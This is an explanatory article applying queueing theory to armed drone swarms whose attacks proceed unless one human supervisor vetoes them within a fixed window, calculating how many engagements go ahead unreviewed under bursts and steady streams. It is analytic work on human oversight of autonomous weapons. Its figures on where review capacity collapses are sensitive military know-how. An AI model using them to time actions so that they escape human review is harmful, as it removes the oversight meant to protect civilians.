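# How simultaneous engagement announcements from a drone swarm queue for one human supervisor

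## How a veto window makes the supervisor a queue

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned aircraft that share information and divide a task. In some designs for armed swarms, a drone that has picked a target sends a notice to a human supervisor and attacks after a set time unless the supervisor cancels the attack. The notice is called an engagement announcement, and the time between it and the attack is called the veto window. A supervisor can examine one announcement, or a few in a row, before their windows close. When many drones send announcements at nearly the same moment, some windows close before the supervisor can examine the announcements, and those attacks go ahead without human review.

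The number of engagements that go ahead this way depends on how fast the announcements arrive, how long the window lasts and how long each examination takes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates these quantities.

### Consent and veto

Under management by consent, a machine proposes an action and waits until a human approves it. Under management by exception, as defined in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), the automation notifies a human that it is going to act and gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. These are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that the engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up in the 1970s, which is reprinted in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999).

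Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted such scales to weapons and kept both the step at which a human must approve an attack before it begins and the step at which a human has limited time to veto it. More recent writers speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, call a function in-the-loop if it cannot proceed without a human decision, and on-the-loop if it can proceed alone while a human supervises and may alter what it does. Fielded weapons also offer a choice of modes. The Patriot air-defence missile has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one, and an account published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the semi-automatic mode as still very much operator-in-the-loop.

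When a supervisor has only one announcement to review and nothing else to do, consent and veto work in nearly the same way, since the supervisor looks at the target and says yes or no. But if the supervisor doesn't answer, the drone attacks the target under veto and leaves it alone under consent.

### The parts of the queue

In *A Queueing Model of Information Flow in a Command and Control System*, Murphy (1962) modeled each level of command as a service counter where discrete pieces of information arrive like customers. Each piece needs a decision from the person in charge, who can act on only one at a time while the others wait. Murphy considered counters that take pieces in order of arrival and counters that take urgent ones first.

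Engagement announcements queue for a swarm's supervisor much as customers queue for a single server, the queueing-theory term for a lone worker who handles one item at a time. The arrival rate is the mean number of announcements that arrive per unit of time, and the review time, *s*, is the mean time the supervisor needs to examine one and decide. Their product is the offered load, *r*. At an offered load of 0.5, the announcements require half of the supervisor's time. Above 1, they require more review time than one person has, whatever order the supervisor takes them in.

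A veto window adds a deadline to Murphy's picture. Each announcement stays in the queue for at most the length of the window, *W*, and then leaves. Queueing theorists call this reneging, after customers who lose patience and walk out. When an announcement reneges, the attack goes ahead. The unreviewed share is the fraction of announced engagements whose window closes before the supervisor finishes reviewing them.

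The relevant *W* is the one measured at the supervisor's console. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, notes that signals between a swarm and its operator are delayed longer than in other types of systems. If the countdown starts on the drone, the time a signal spends on the radio link is subtracted from the time for review.

The running example uses a window of 30 seconds and a mean review time of 10 seconds. These values are illustrative, not measured, although an experiment with four simulated drones did use a 30-second veto. The window is therefore three review times long, and the offered load reaches 1 at six announcements a minute. The supervisor has little influence over the announcement rate. Murphy concluded that the efficiency of a command system depends primarily on the commander's own policy about how much information the system generates. In a swarm, the designers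 and the commander who launches it make the corresponding choices.

### The same overload under consent and under veto

Suppose that one announcement arrives every 5 seconds for five minutes, 60 in all, and that each review takes exactly 10 seconds, so the offered load is 2. Under consent, the supervisor has dealt with 30 requests by the end of the five minutes, and 30 more are waiting. The last of them waits almost five minutes before its review begins. The supervisor reviews every attack before it happens, but attacks are delayed. Drones circle and targets move off while requests wait, and a commander can see the cause of the delay on the supervisor's screen.

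Under veto with a 30-second window, every attack takes place on time unless the supervisor cancels it. The last window closes 5 minutes and 25 seconds after the first announcement, which leaves time for at most 32 reviews, so at least 28 of the 60 engagements go unreviewed. Expired announcements drop out of the queue, so no long backlog builds up and the screen rarely shows more than about six at once. Because the attacks also stay on schedule, someone would have to compare the list of attacks with a log of finished reviews to discover that reviews were missed.

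Air traffic controllers raised a related worry when Dekker and Woods asked them to work through incidents in an imagined future airspace, where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only for exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft had lost its radio, and a participant proposed that every other aircraft state its intentions before manoeuvring, in effect an announcement scheme. The group judged that this would overwhelm the controllers. One controller said of receiving such messages during an emergency, "I couldn't care less!" The group was only four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher, working from static radar pictures without a hard time limit, so their judgement is expert opinion, not a measurement of overload.

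Consent can fail under pressure too. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* reports on 30 pilots who flew eight descent scenarios, each with a conflict hidden in an air traffic clearance or in the way the automation carried it out. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the machine. A backlog of requests therefore shows the true overload only if the supervisor does not rush. Sharkey rejects both approval and veto schemes for weapons. He objects to approval because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. He makes the same objection to the veto, and adds that an attack which proceeds unless a human intervenes undermines presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians. That legal objection would apply even at one announcement an hour, whereas the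 queueing problem arises only with many announcements.

Designers still have a reason to consider a veto. Cummings and Mitchell (2006) warn that too little automation can overload an operator's working memory under time pressure, while too much can reduce the operator's awareness of the situation. With a veto instead of consent, the supervisor no longer has to answer every request, but a supervisor who means to examine every target has as much work as before.

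### Why one at a time, and what that leaves out

The single-server model assumes that people solve hard problems one at a time, though they can switch rapidly between tasks. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) describe humans as "serial processors" in complex problem-solving. Hard problems that arrive together therefore form a queue. Deciding whether a blurred figure on a roof holds a rifle or a length of pipe is one such problem. Crandall (2009) similarly assumes, in a model of one operator with several vehicles, that the operator interacts with each vehicle individually, not with the group.

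Some reviews are much easier than others. If a drone announces an attack on the supervisor's own troops, a glance at the map may be enough for a veto. A model can account for such cases with a lower mean review time, but the queue moves less regularly when some reviews take one second and others thirty than when every review takes ten.

When eight drones announce attacks on eight trucks in one convoy, the supervisor may recognise the convoy and make a single decision, so the queue holds one item instead of eight. Swarm control suits this kind of grouping. Verbruggen points out that the operator steers a swarm, or subsets of it, collectively, and Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich favour central designs in which the human deals mainly with one decision-making node. Whether one decision is as thorough as eight reviews depends on the vehicles. If the seventh is an ambulance, a supervisor who examines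 only the convoy as a whole will miss it. Sharkey distrusts quick recognition for this reason. He argues that fast, automatic reasoning makes a coherent story out of whatever is in view and ignores what is absent. For example, a man firing a rifle looks like an enemy until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is after his goats.

So the one-at-a-time model is probably too pessimistic for a uniform group of targets in open country, but it seems about right for scattered, dissimilar or doubtful targets.

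### Three ways to miss a review

An engagement can pass without a real review because the supervisor never opens the announcement, opens it but doesn't decide before the window closes, or decides too fast for the decision to count as a review.

Unopened announcements are a straightforward case of reneging, which queue models with deadlines include. In these models, however, a free supervisor usually turns to the next announcement at once. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish time a vehicle spends waiting in line from time it spends waiting because the operator has not realised that it needs attention. An announcement that expires unnoticed is also unopened, but a simple queue model does not account for it.

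The modeller must decide what happens when the veto window closes during a review. In some queue models, a customer who has reached the counter stays until the service ends. A drone following this rule would wait to attack until the review ended. Under a strict veto window, the clock keeps running during the review. In the running example, if the supervisor opens an announcement 25 seconds after it arrived, the window closes 5 seconds later, halfway through an average review, and the other announcements have lost those 5 seconds too. The unreviewed share as defined above includes both unopened announcements and those that expired during review.

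A supervisor who runs out of time halfway through a review could veto on suspicion. Dekker and Woods describe this problem among controllers, who had thin grounds for intervening early but little time left to act if they waited for evidence. When one controller suggested taking all the incoming traffic under direct control, another predicted "a mad scramble".

A count of finished reviews doesn't show which decisions were hurried, and hurrying improves the count. In the overload above, with 12 announcements a minute, a supervisor who cuts the review from 10 seconds to 2 lowers the offered load from 2 to 0.4, and nearly every announcement gets a decision in time, but those decisions may be worse. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, summarises research in which people under growing time pressure used less information, or used it more shallowly, and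 tended to lock in on one strategy. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, take it as a premise that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

Queueing theory can't distinguish a quick review from a reflex, so someone has to set a minimum review time on psychological or legal grounds and count every faster decision as a missing review. Sharkey asks for sufficient time to deliberate but gives no number. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require a decision window of at least 5 seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, because an operator with less than a few seconds can become a rubber stamp. That minimum applies to the window,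 so it guarantees 5 seconds of review only if the supervisor can open each announcement the moment it arrives.

### Why announcements cluster

The overload example spaced its announcements evenly. A swarm is unlikely to do so, and the reasons lie in what makes it a swarm.

Drones in a swarm share what they sense. In the central designs that Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich describe, one node gathers information from the entire swarm, so a column of vehicles that one drone detects becomes a set of targets for all the drones. The central node also assigns targets across the whole swarm and, when new ones appear, replans and sends updated commands to every unit. Swarms without a central planner may assign targets by voting or by auction, as Verbruggen explains, and an auction can release many assignments at once when it ends.

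Verbruggen's list of conceivable missions includes overpowering air defences and engulfing warships, which work best if the drones arrive together. If every drone has the same veto window, each announcement precedes its attack by the same interval, so simultaneous attacks mean simultaneous announcements. Cummings and Mitchell addressed a smaller version of this problem with only four independent aircraft. One version of their planning software searched the schedule for "bottlenecks", periods when several aircraft were due to arm, fire or assess damage at the same time and all needed the operator. Even with one operator and three drones, as in a 2026 test, two announcements must wait if all three arrive together.

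Announcements can cluster more or less tightly. Verbruggen mentions that engineers program some randomness into the units of a swarm so that they do not all take the same action at once. A designer could also stagger the announcements for attacks that land together by giving some a longer window, but the supervisor would then have to judge those targets earlier, when more can still change before the strike. Neither Verbruggen nor Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich report timed announcements from a working swarm, so the clustering is inferred from design.

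When announcements cluster, the supervisor has long quiet spells with sudden peaks. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich identify this switch from passive monitoring to urgent work as a problem for people who supervise in real time. Clustering also makes averages misleading. Ten announcements need 100 seconds of review, which is a small part of an hour if they are spread out, but if they all arrive within one second, the supervisor has only a 30-second window to review them.

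## One burst of announcements, worked by hand

The simplest case is a single burst with nothing after it. *N* announcements reach the supervisor's console at the same moment, all with the same window *W*. The supervisor immediately opens one, spends exactly *s* seconds on it and goes straight to the next.

Operations researchers call this a clearing system because all the work is present at the start and the server works until none is left. In *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System*, Argon, Ziya and Righter (2007) studied one in which jobs leave if they wait too long. They looked for the order of treatment that loses the fewest patients when casualties of a disaster or terrorist attack need the same scarce operating room. Nobody knows exactly how long each patient can wait, but every veto window in the burst has the same known length. Since the reviews are also identical, their order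 doesn't affect how many announcements the supervisor reviews in time.

### Fixed review times

The reviews end at *s*, 2*s*, 3*s* and so on. A review counts if it ends by the time the window closes, so the number finished is the whole part of *W*/*s*, or *N* if the burst is smaller than that. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down:

unreviewed share = 1 − min(*N*, ⌊*W*/*s*⌋) / *N*

In the running example, with a 30-second window and 10-second reviews, the supervisor completes reviews at 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Nine attacks in a burst of 12 (75%) therefore go ahead unreviewed, but none do in a burst of 3. Rounding down to whole reviews can matter a good deal. If each review takes 11 seconds, the third is still running when the windows close, and the unreviewed share in the burst of 12 rises to 83%.

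The formula assumes a strict veto window, which can close during a review. Argon and colleagues apply the deadline only to the start of service, since a surgeon does not abandon an operation halfway. *Queueing Theory with Reneging* (Bocquet, 2005), a review written for Australia's defence science organisation, gives a military example of each rule. Under the first, a sonar or radar contact can vanish while the operator is still identifying it. Under the second, a ship or missile crossing an interception zone escapes if the defender does not get to it in time.

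### Review times that vary

Some targets take longer to judge than others. The easiest way to model this is to draw review times from an exponential distribution, which makes short reviews common and long ones rare. With a mean of 10 seconds, 18% of reviews end within 2 seconds and 5% last longer than 30.

The exponential distribution is also memoryless. A review that has already lasted 20 seconds has, on average, another 10 to go, the same as one that has just begun. That is a strange property for the examination of a target, but it makes the sum short. As long as announcements remain, the supervisor finishes reviews at intervals that are independent and exponential, and events spaced in this way form what mathematicians call a Poisson process. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a course text, proves that the number of such events in a fixed time follows the Poisson distribution,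 and notes that the events can be departures as well as arrivals. With *m* = *W*/*s*, the probability that the supervisor finishes exactly *k* reviews is

*P*(*k*) = *m*^*k* · *e*^(−*m*) / *k*!

for every *k* below *N*. The remaining probability belongs to the outcome in which the supervisor finishes all *N*.

In the running example *m* is 3. The supervisor finishes no review with probability 5%, one with probability 15%, two with 22%, and three or more with 58%. For a burst of 3, the average number finished is

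(1 × 0.149) + (2 × 0.224) + (3 × 0.577) = 2.33

so about 22% of the engagements go unreviewed, where fixed review times gave zero. The mean review is no longer than before. The loss arises because a slow run costs reviews, while a fast run earns nothing in return. A supervisor who gets through all three in 18 seconds has no use for the other 12.

In a burst of 12, the supervisor always has another announcement to open, so fast reviews make up for slow ones and the average share of attacks that go ahead without a finished review stays at 75%. Individual bursts vary widely, though. The supervisor finishes six or more reviews in about 8% of them. In 5%, the first review outlasts the window, so all 12 attacks go ahead without a finished review even though the supervisor worked the whole time.

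If the supervisor only had to start each review before the deadline, and the drone held its attack while the review was under way, the unreviewed share would fall to 8% in the burst of 3 and to 67% in the burst of 12.

It is uncertain whether reviews vary this much. Cummings and Mitchell timed operators from selecting a drone that needed help to sending it a solution. The mean was 81.5 seconds and the standard deviation was 57.6 seconds, which gives a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.71. The ratio is 1 for an exponential distribution and 0 for fixed times. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the tasks included replanning as well as decisions about weapons, and the data pool different people and displays.

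Bocquet describes a family of distributions, named after the telephone engineer A. K. Erlang, that fall between fixed and exponential review times. In the two-stage version, the standard deviation is 0.71 times the mean. It treats each review as two exponential steps averaging 5 seconds each, perhaps finding the target in the image and then judging it. About 20% of a burst of 3 and 77% of a burst of 12 then go unreviewed, close to the exponential results. The chance of finishing no reviews drops from 5% to under 2%, so that figure is much more sensitive to the choice of distribution.

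### Noticing and orienting

Now suppose the supervisor takes *d* seconds to notice the burst and work out what is happening, instead of opening the first announcement the instant it arrives. That leaves *W* − *d* seconds for reviews, and with fixed review times the supervisor finishes (*W* − *d*)/*s* of them, rounded down. A delay of 5 seconds leaves 25 seconds, enough for two reviews instead of three, and the unreviewed share in the burst of 12 rises from 75% to 83%.

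That result depends partly on the round numbers. Three 10-second reviews fill a 30-second window exactly, so any delay of up to 10 seconds leaves time for only two. If review times are exponentially distributed, the loss is gradual. A 5-second delay lowers the average number of completed reviews from 3 to 2.5, which leaves 79% of announcements unreviewed on average, and raises the chance of completing none from 5% to 8%.

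Delays can be much longer than 5 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell write that an operator who has lost track of the situation may take from seconds to minutes to realise that a vehicle needs attention. A delay of more than 20 seconds would leave no time for even one 10-second review. Twelve announcements at once, with an alarm, are presumably harder to overlook than one drone that has quietly gone off course, so the delay for a burst may well be at the short end of that range.

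The supervisor also needs time to build up a new picture of the scene after each move from one target to the next. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because their software recorded which drone an operator was working on but not when the operator had regained awareness of the situation. If the measured review time runs from opening an announcement to deciding on it, *s* already includes this time. If it has to be added to *s*, it recurs with every announcement, and in a long window it reduces the number of reviews more than a single delay at the start would. In a 60-second window, one 5-second delay leaves time for five 10-second reviews, while a 5-second delay before every review leaves time for four.

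### How the share grows with the burst

The table gives the unreviewed share, assuming no noticing delay. In each cell, the first figure is for fixed review times and the second is for exponential ones.

| Window | Mean review time | Burst of 3 | Burst of 6 | Burst of 12 | Burst of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 20 s | 67% / 53% | 83% / 75% | 92% / 88% | 96% / 94% |
| 30 s | 10 s | 0% / 22% | 50% / 51% | 75% / 75% | 88% / 88% |
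| 30 s | 5 s | 0% / 3% | 0% / 16% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 75% |
| 60 s | 10 s | 0% / 3% | 0% / 16% | 50% / 50% | 75% / 75% |
| 120 s | 10 s | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 11% | 50% / 50% |

The third and fourth rows are identical because the share depends only on *N* and the ratio *W*/*s*. Halving the review time therefore has the same effect on the count as doubling the window, but it may affect the quality of the decisions very differently.

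In the first row, the two figures in a cell can differ partly because a 20-second review fits into the window one and a half times, and with fixed times only the one whole review counts. In the other rows, the gap is widest when the number of announcements equals the number of reviews that fit, as with 3 announcements in the second row. The unreviewed share is then 22% when three reviews fit, 16% when six fit and 11% when twelve fit. It falls roughly with the inverse square root of that number, so even with a long window, a designer who gives the supervisor exactly enough time on average must still expect missed reviews.

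For large bursts both figures approach 1 − *W*/(*sN*). Rearranged, the window needed to hold the unreviewed share at some level *U* is

*W* = (1 − *U*) · *s* · *N*

which grows in proportion to the burst. With 10-second reviews, keeping the share at 25% takes a window of 90 seconds for 12 announcements, 3 minutes for 24, and 12 and a half minutes for 100. In that last window a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres, so the target may no longer be where the drone found it. If the window stays at 30 seconds, the supervisor still finishes three reviews however many drones take part, and each announcement after the third adds one unreviewed attack.

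### Announcements a few seconds apart

Real announcements are unlikely to arrive at exactly the same instant, but small differences don't change the result. If 12 arrive over one second, the last window closes at 31 seconds and the supervisor still finishes only three reviews. A fourth becomes possible only if the last announcement comes at least 10 seconds after the first.

For the supervisor to review all of them, the gaps must be much longer. Let *g* be the gap between one announcement and the next, shorter than *s*, and let the supervisor take them in order of arrival. The last one arrives at (*N* − 1)*g* and its window closes *W* later, while its review ends at *Ns*. The supervisor therefore reviews everything if

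*Ns* ≤ (*N* − 1)*g* + *W*, or *g* ≥ (*Ns* − *W*) / (*N* − 1)

For 12 announcements in the running example, the gap *g* must be at least 90/11, or 8.2 seconds, which spreads the burst over a minute and a half. For 24, it must be at least 9.1 seconds. As the series gets longer, the necessary gap approaches the full review time of 10 seconds, because the window leaves time for a fixed backlog of only a few announcements.

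Gaps that are somewhat too short can leave most engagements unreviewed. Suppose the 12 announcements come 5 seconds apart and the supervisor always opens the oldest one whose window is still open. The supervisor finishes the first five reviews in time, the fifth just as its window closes. The supervisor then opens the sixth announcement with 5 seconds left, and its window closes halfway through the review. The same happens with the remaining six, so seven of the 12 engagements, or 58%, go unreviewed. A supervisor who skipped announcements with too little time left would finish eight reviews instead of five. The exact pattern depends on fixed review times, since with varying times a few quick reviews would fit into the last 5 seconds.

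Bocquet reports a general result behind this example. When customers arrive one at a time, all have the same time limit and the server takes them in order, every customer gets at least some service, and those who run out of time do so while being served. A log of opened announcements would then show that the supervisor had looked at all 12 targets, but it would show only three if the announcements had arrived at exactly the same time.

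Often a second burst will arrive before the first has cleared. The supervisor then has from the first arrival until the last window closes to review both. Two bursts of 12 that arrive more than 30 seconds apart allow three reviews each, or six in total. If the second arrives 20 seconds after the first, its windows close at 50 seconds and the supervisor finishes five reviews out of 24 announcements, so the unreviewed share rises from 75% to 79%. If it arrives after 10 seconds, only four reviews fit and the share is 83%. A burst of 3 takes the full 30 seconds to clear, so if another 3 arrive at 20 seconds, the supervisor cannot finish the last of them, though either burst alone could have been fully reviewed.

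A supervisor can also waste time on an announcement that has already expired. With the 5-second noticing delay, the third review runs from 25 to 35 seconds, but the attack goes ahead at 30. If another burst arrives at 30 seconds, the supervisor can finish three of the new reviews by dropping the expired one, but only two by completing it first. Li and Glazebrook (2010), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programing Approach to the Development of Heuristics*, describe a variant of the clearing system in which the server always spends the full service time, even on a job lost partway through. Gaver and Jacobs (1999), in *Servicing Impatient Tasks That Have Uncertain Outcomes*, point out that removing expired tasks from a queue raises the chances of the others. The console should therefore show immediately when an attack can no longer be stopped.

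Hand calculation is impractical when bursts keep coming at random times. *Extension of the loss probability formula to an overloaded queue* (Kim and Kim, 2018) gives a formula for the share of customers lost when they arrive in batches and have limited patience. The formula holds at offered loads both above and below 1.

### Which way the assumptions err

Most of these results assume equal windows. In a large burst, that assumption tends to overstate the unreviewed share. If six of the 12 announcements had 15-second windows and six had 45-second windows, the average would still be 30 seconds, but the supervisor could work for 45 seconds and finish four reviews instead of three. In a small burst, the assumption can understate the unreviewed share. If three announcements have windows of 5, 30 and 55 seconds, the supervisor can't review the first in time in any order, whereas three equal windows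 of 30 seconds allow a review of each. Unequal windows also make the order matter, and Argon and colleagues found that the best order can then depend on how many jobs of each kind are still waiting.

The model also counts each target as a separate decision, so the share is too high when one decision can cover several targets. If the 12 targets form three convoys of four and the supervisor can judge a convoy in 10 seconds, three decisions cover the whole burst, though the supervisor may then miss an ambulance in one of the convoys.

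Other assumptions make the share too low. The supervisor in the model has no other duties, never pauses between reviews and works as fast on the twelfth announcement as on the first. Fatigue can hardly matter within 30 seconds, but it could over an hour of repeated bursts. *Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer because of lapses in attention. Its simulation matched the experimental data more closely when it included this effect.

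A finished review may still be wrong. Gaver and Jacobs built a queue in which the server can mistake one type of task for another, or can declare a task complete when it is not. Such mistakes affect how many bad attacks get through, but not the share of targets left unreviewed. Suppose a supervisor who finishes a review recognises nine out of ten targets that should be spared, and that those targets are no more likely than others to be reviewed. In the burst of 12, the supervisor reviews a quarter of the targets and so stops about 22% of the attacks that should be stopped. Even a supervisor who never made a mistake would stop only 25%, so in a burst of this size more time would help far more than better judgement.

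## A steady stream of announcements with deadlines

A single burst is over when its last window closes. If the drones keep finding targets for an hour, new announcements reach the supervisor while older ones are still waiting, and the useful figure is the long-run share of attacks that go ahead unreviewed. Operations researchers have had a formula for this share since 1957. It assumes that announcements arrive one at a time and independently of each other.

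### Aircraft as customers

D. Y. Barrer, who worked at the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group of the Institute for Defense Analyses in Washington, derived the formula with air defence in mind. Improbable Research's *How waiting in line is like war* quotes the opening of one of his papers, which begins with telephone callers and a man who wants a haircut in his lunch hour, then turns to an attacking aircraft that stays within range of the guns for only a limited time. The defenders serve an aircraft by shooting it down, and an aircraft that flies out of range first counts as a customer who left before being served.

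Barrer published two papers in the same 1957 issue of *Operations Research*. In *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks*, he gave every customer the same fixed time and let the clerk pick at random among those present. He derived the rate at which customers escape and compared it with random simulations. In *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service*, he took customers in order of arrival and distinguished two kinds of deadline, which can be called the start rule and the finish rule. Under the start rule, a service need only begin in time, while under the finish rule it must also end in time. Later papers keep this distinction in their notation. *Stationarity of pure delay systems and queues with impatient customers*, which credits Barrer for its notation, uses *b* for patience that can run out only before service begins, and *Construction of a stationary FIFO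 queue with impatient customers* (2008) uses *e* for patience that can run out until service ends.

In 1964, Daley's *Single-Server Queueing Systems with Uniformly Limited Queueing Time* gave a general solution for the finish rule, covering random arrivals and any distribution of service times. I. N. Kovalenko had claimed that his own results contradicted Barrer's, but Daley's results agreed with both, and he attributed the claim to a misunderstanding of notation. Forty years later, Bocquet put these solutions into a form that fits into a spreadsheet and included versions for several servers.

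### The two formulas

Suppose that announcements arrive at random, which means that one is equally likely to come in any second, whatever has happened before. Review times are exponentially distributed with mean *s*. The supervisor takes announcements in order of arrival and is never idle while one is waiting. Two numbers then determine the result, the offered load *r* and the length of the window measured in mean reviews, *W*/*s*. The formulas are shorter with an abbreviation:

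*E* = *e*^(−(1 − *r*) · *W*/*s*)

If a review need only start before the window closes,

unreviewed share = *r*(1 − *r*)*E* / (1 − *r*²*E*), or 1 / (2 + *W*/*s*) when *r* = 1

If it must also finish before the window closes,

unreviewed share = (1 − *r*)*E* / (1 − *rE*), or 1 / (1 + *W*/*s*) when *r* = 1

The case *r* = 1 needs its own expression because the general one turns into zero divided by zero there.

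The formulas are easiest to understand by tracking the backlog, the time that an announcement arriving now would wait before the supervisor opened it. The backlog falls by one second every second while the supervisor works, and jumps with each new announcement. Daley compared such a queue to a dam of limited capacity. Under the finish rule, the capacity is *W*, because everything now on the console will be reviewed or expire within that time. Review work that exceeds this capacity is lost, like water over the dam's spillway.

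Over a long period, the backlog must fall below any given level as often as it jumps above it. With random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, this makes a backlog near *x* seconds *e*^(−(1 − *r*)*x*/*s*) times as likely as one near zero. *E* is this ratio at *x* = *W*, the full window. In the running example of a 30-second window and 10-second reviews, *E* is 0.22 at an offered load of 0.5, so a backlog near 30 seconds is about a fifth as likely as one near zero. At a load of 2, *E* is 20, and the backlog is nearly always close to 30 seconds.

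Every jump past the level *W* is an announcement whose review cannot end in time. Counting these jumps gives an unreviewed share equal to the fraction of time the supervisor is idle, multiplied by *E*. Under the finish rule, the idle fraction is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *rE*), and the product is the formula above. At a load of 0.5, the unreviewed share is 0.563 × 0.223, or 12.6%. Under the start rule, the backlog can rise above *W* because a review that has begun always runs to its end. An announcement expires if it arrives while the backlog is above *W*. The same counting then gives an unreviewed share of *r* times the idle fraction times *E*, with an idle fraction of (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*²*E*).

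Daley also proved that the finish-rule queue settles into a steady state at any offered load, except when arrivals and reviews are both perfectly regular. A queue of requests under management by consent keeps growing at any load above 1.

The finish rule fits a strict veto window, while the start rule fits a drone that holds its attack during a review. These are the results for the running example:

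| Announcements a minute | Offered load | Start rule | Finish rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| 4.8 | 0.8 | 13.5% | 19.6% |
| 6 | 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 12 | 2 | 50.6% | 51.3% |

At three announcements a minute, the supervisor is idle more than half the time, yet one attack in eight goes ahead without a finished review. Queueing causes only some of these failures. With exponentially distributed review times, 5% of reviews would outlast a 30-second window even if announcements came once a day. The remaining failures occur because some announcements arrive while the supervisor is reviewing another.

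A hold on opened announcements would more than halve the loss at this load, but a drone whose window closes during a review would wait another 10 seconds on average. At 12 announcements a minute, the hold would reduce the loss by less than one percentage point.

### Longer windows

Doubling the window from 30 seconds to 60 has very different effects at different loads. All the figures below use the finish rule.

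| Offered load | 30-second window | 60-second window | 120-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

Below a load of 1, the supervisor falls behind only when several announcements come close together or one review runs long, and catches up afterwards. A longer window lets more announcements wait until the supervisor catches up, which is how, in Bocquet's account, a longer permitted wait smooths out fluctuations in the arrival rate. The window needed to bring the unreviewed share down to 1% grows steeply as the load approaches 1, from 78 seconds at a load of 0.5 to about two and a half minutes at 0.8, four minutes at 0.9 and sixteen and a half minutes at 1.

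When the load *r* is above 1, the supervisor never has spare time to catch up. Working without pause, they finish one review every *s* seconds on average, or 1/*r* of what arrives, so at least 1 − 1/*r* of the attacks go ahead unreviewed. This minimum is 50% at a load of 2 and 67% at a load of 3, whatever the window. At a load of 2, extending the window from 30 seconds to two minutes would delay every attack by a minute and a half and increase the share reviewed by 1.3 percentage points.

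In a single burst, halving the review time had the same effect as doubling the window, but in a steady stream it reduces the share of unreviewed announcements much more. At 12 announcements a minute, a 60-second window with 10-second reviews leaves 50% unreviewed, while a 30-second window with 5-second reviews leaves 14%. The ratio *W*/*s* is 6 in both cases, but the shorter review also lowers the offered load from 2 to 1.

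The formulas assume that *s* stays constant however busy the supervisor is. *Queue & AI* (2026) drops that assumption in a queueing model of people who check the output of AI systems. When the reviewer's attention becomes scarce, the best policy in that model is to pass more low- and medium-risk drafts unchecked and spend less effort on the riskier drafts that are still checked. A supervisor who adapted this way would lower the offered load and move up the table, but the reviews behind each percentage would be less thorough.

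### Announcements that expire on the screen

Suppose announcement A reaches the console at noon and announcement B four seconds later, each with a 30-second window. The supervisor is finished with A by 30 seconds after noon, because either the review is done or the drone has attacked. B's window stays open for another four seconds, so the supervisor can at least start reviewing it. The same argument applies to B and the next announcement, and so on. Daley uses this argument to explain why customers served in order run out of time only while they are with the server. In a swarm, any attack that went ahead before its review was finished would happen while its target was on the supervisor's screen.

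The time a supervisor has to review each target depends on the gaps between announcements. If target A's window expires during its review, the time left for the next target, B, equals the time between the two announcements. At 12 announcements a minute, that averages 5 seconds. Longer windows don't change these gaps. If the windows last two minutes and the supervisor has fallen behind, B waits far longer on the console but still gets only about 5 seconds of review.

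The argument holds only if the windows are equal and the announcements arrive separately. *Response Time Distribution in a D-MAP/PH/1 Queue with General Customer Impatience* (Van Velthoven, Van Houdt and Blondia, 2005) models customers who differ in patience, some of whom leave while still in line. If A has a 30-second window and B has only 10 seconds, a 20-second review of A means that the supervisor never sees B.

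With exponential review times, the fraction of time the supervisor is busy equals *r* multiplied by the reviewed share, even though the supervisor also spends time on unfinished reviews. Van Velthoven and colleagues call this unexpected and explain that the deadline cuts off long reviews more often than short ones. The finished reviews are therefore shorter than average, and the time saved on them exactly equals the time spent on the unfinished ones. With fixed review times there is no such saving, because every finished review takes the full 10 seconds.

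### The spread of review times

That difference has large consequences under the finish rule. Bocquet gives solutions for fixed review times and for reviews made up of exponential stages. With a 30-second window and a mean review of 10 seconds, they yield the following unreviewed shares:

| Offered load | Fixed times | Two stages | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.7% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
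| 1 | 29.9% | 27.3% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 80.1% | 62.6% | 51.3% |

At low load, regular reviews help, since none of them outlasts the window and few cause a long wait. In overload they are much worse than irregular ones, because a 10-second review that starts 5 seconds before the deadline cannot finish. If one announcement has just expired on the screen, the supervisor can finish the next only if the two arrived at least 10 seconds apart, which at 12 a minute happens 14% of the time. The supervisor is busy for almost all of every minute, but only 24 seconds go into reviews that finish. The other 36 go into reviews that the deadline cuts off. Doubling the window leaves the unreviewed share at 80%, so a supervisor who works this way cannot get near the floor of 50%. At a load of 3 the share is 94%.

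Bocquet blames this collapse on taking announcements strictly in order, which he calls a "dumb server" model. At a load of 2, a supervisor who skipped announcements with less than 10 seconds left would lose about 51% of all announcements instead of 80%.

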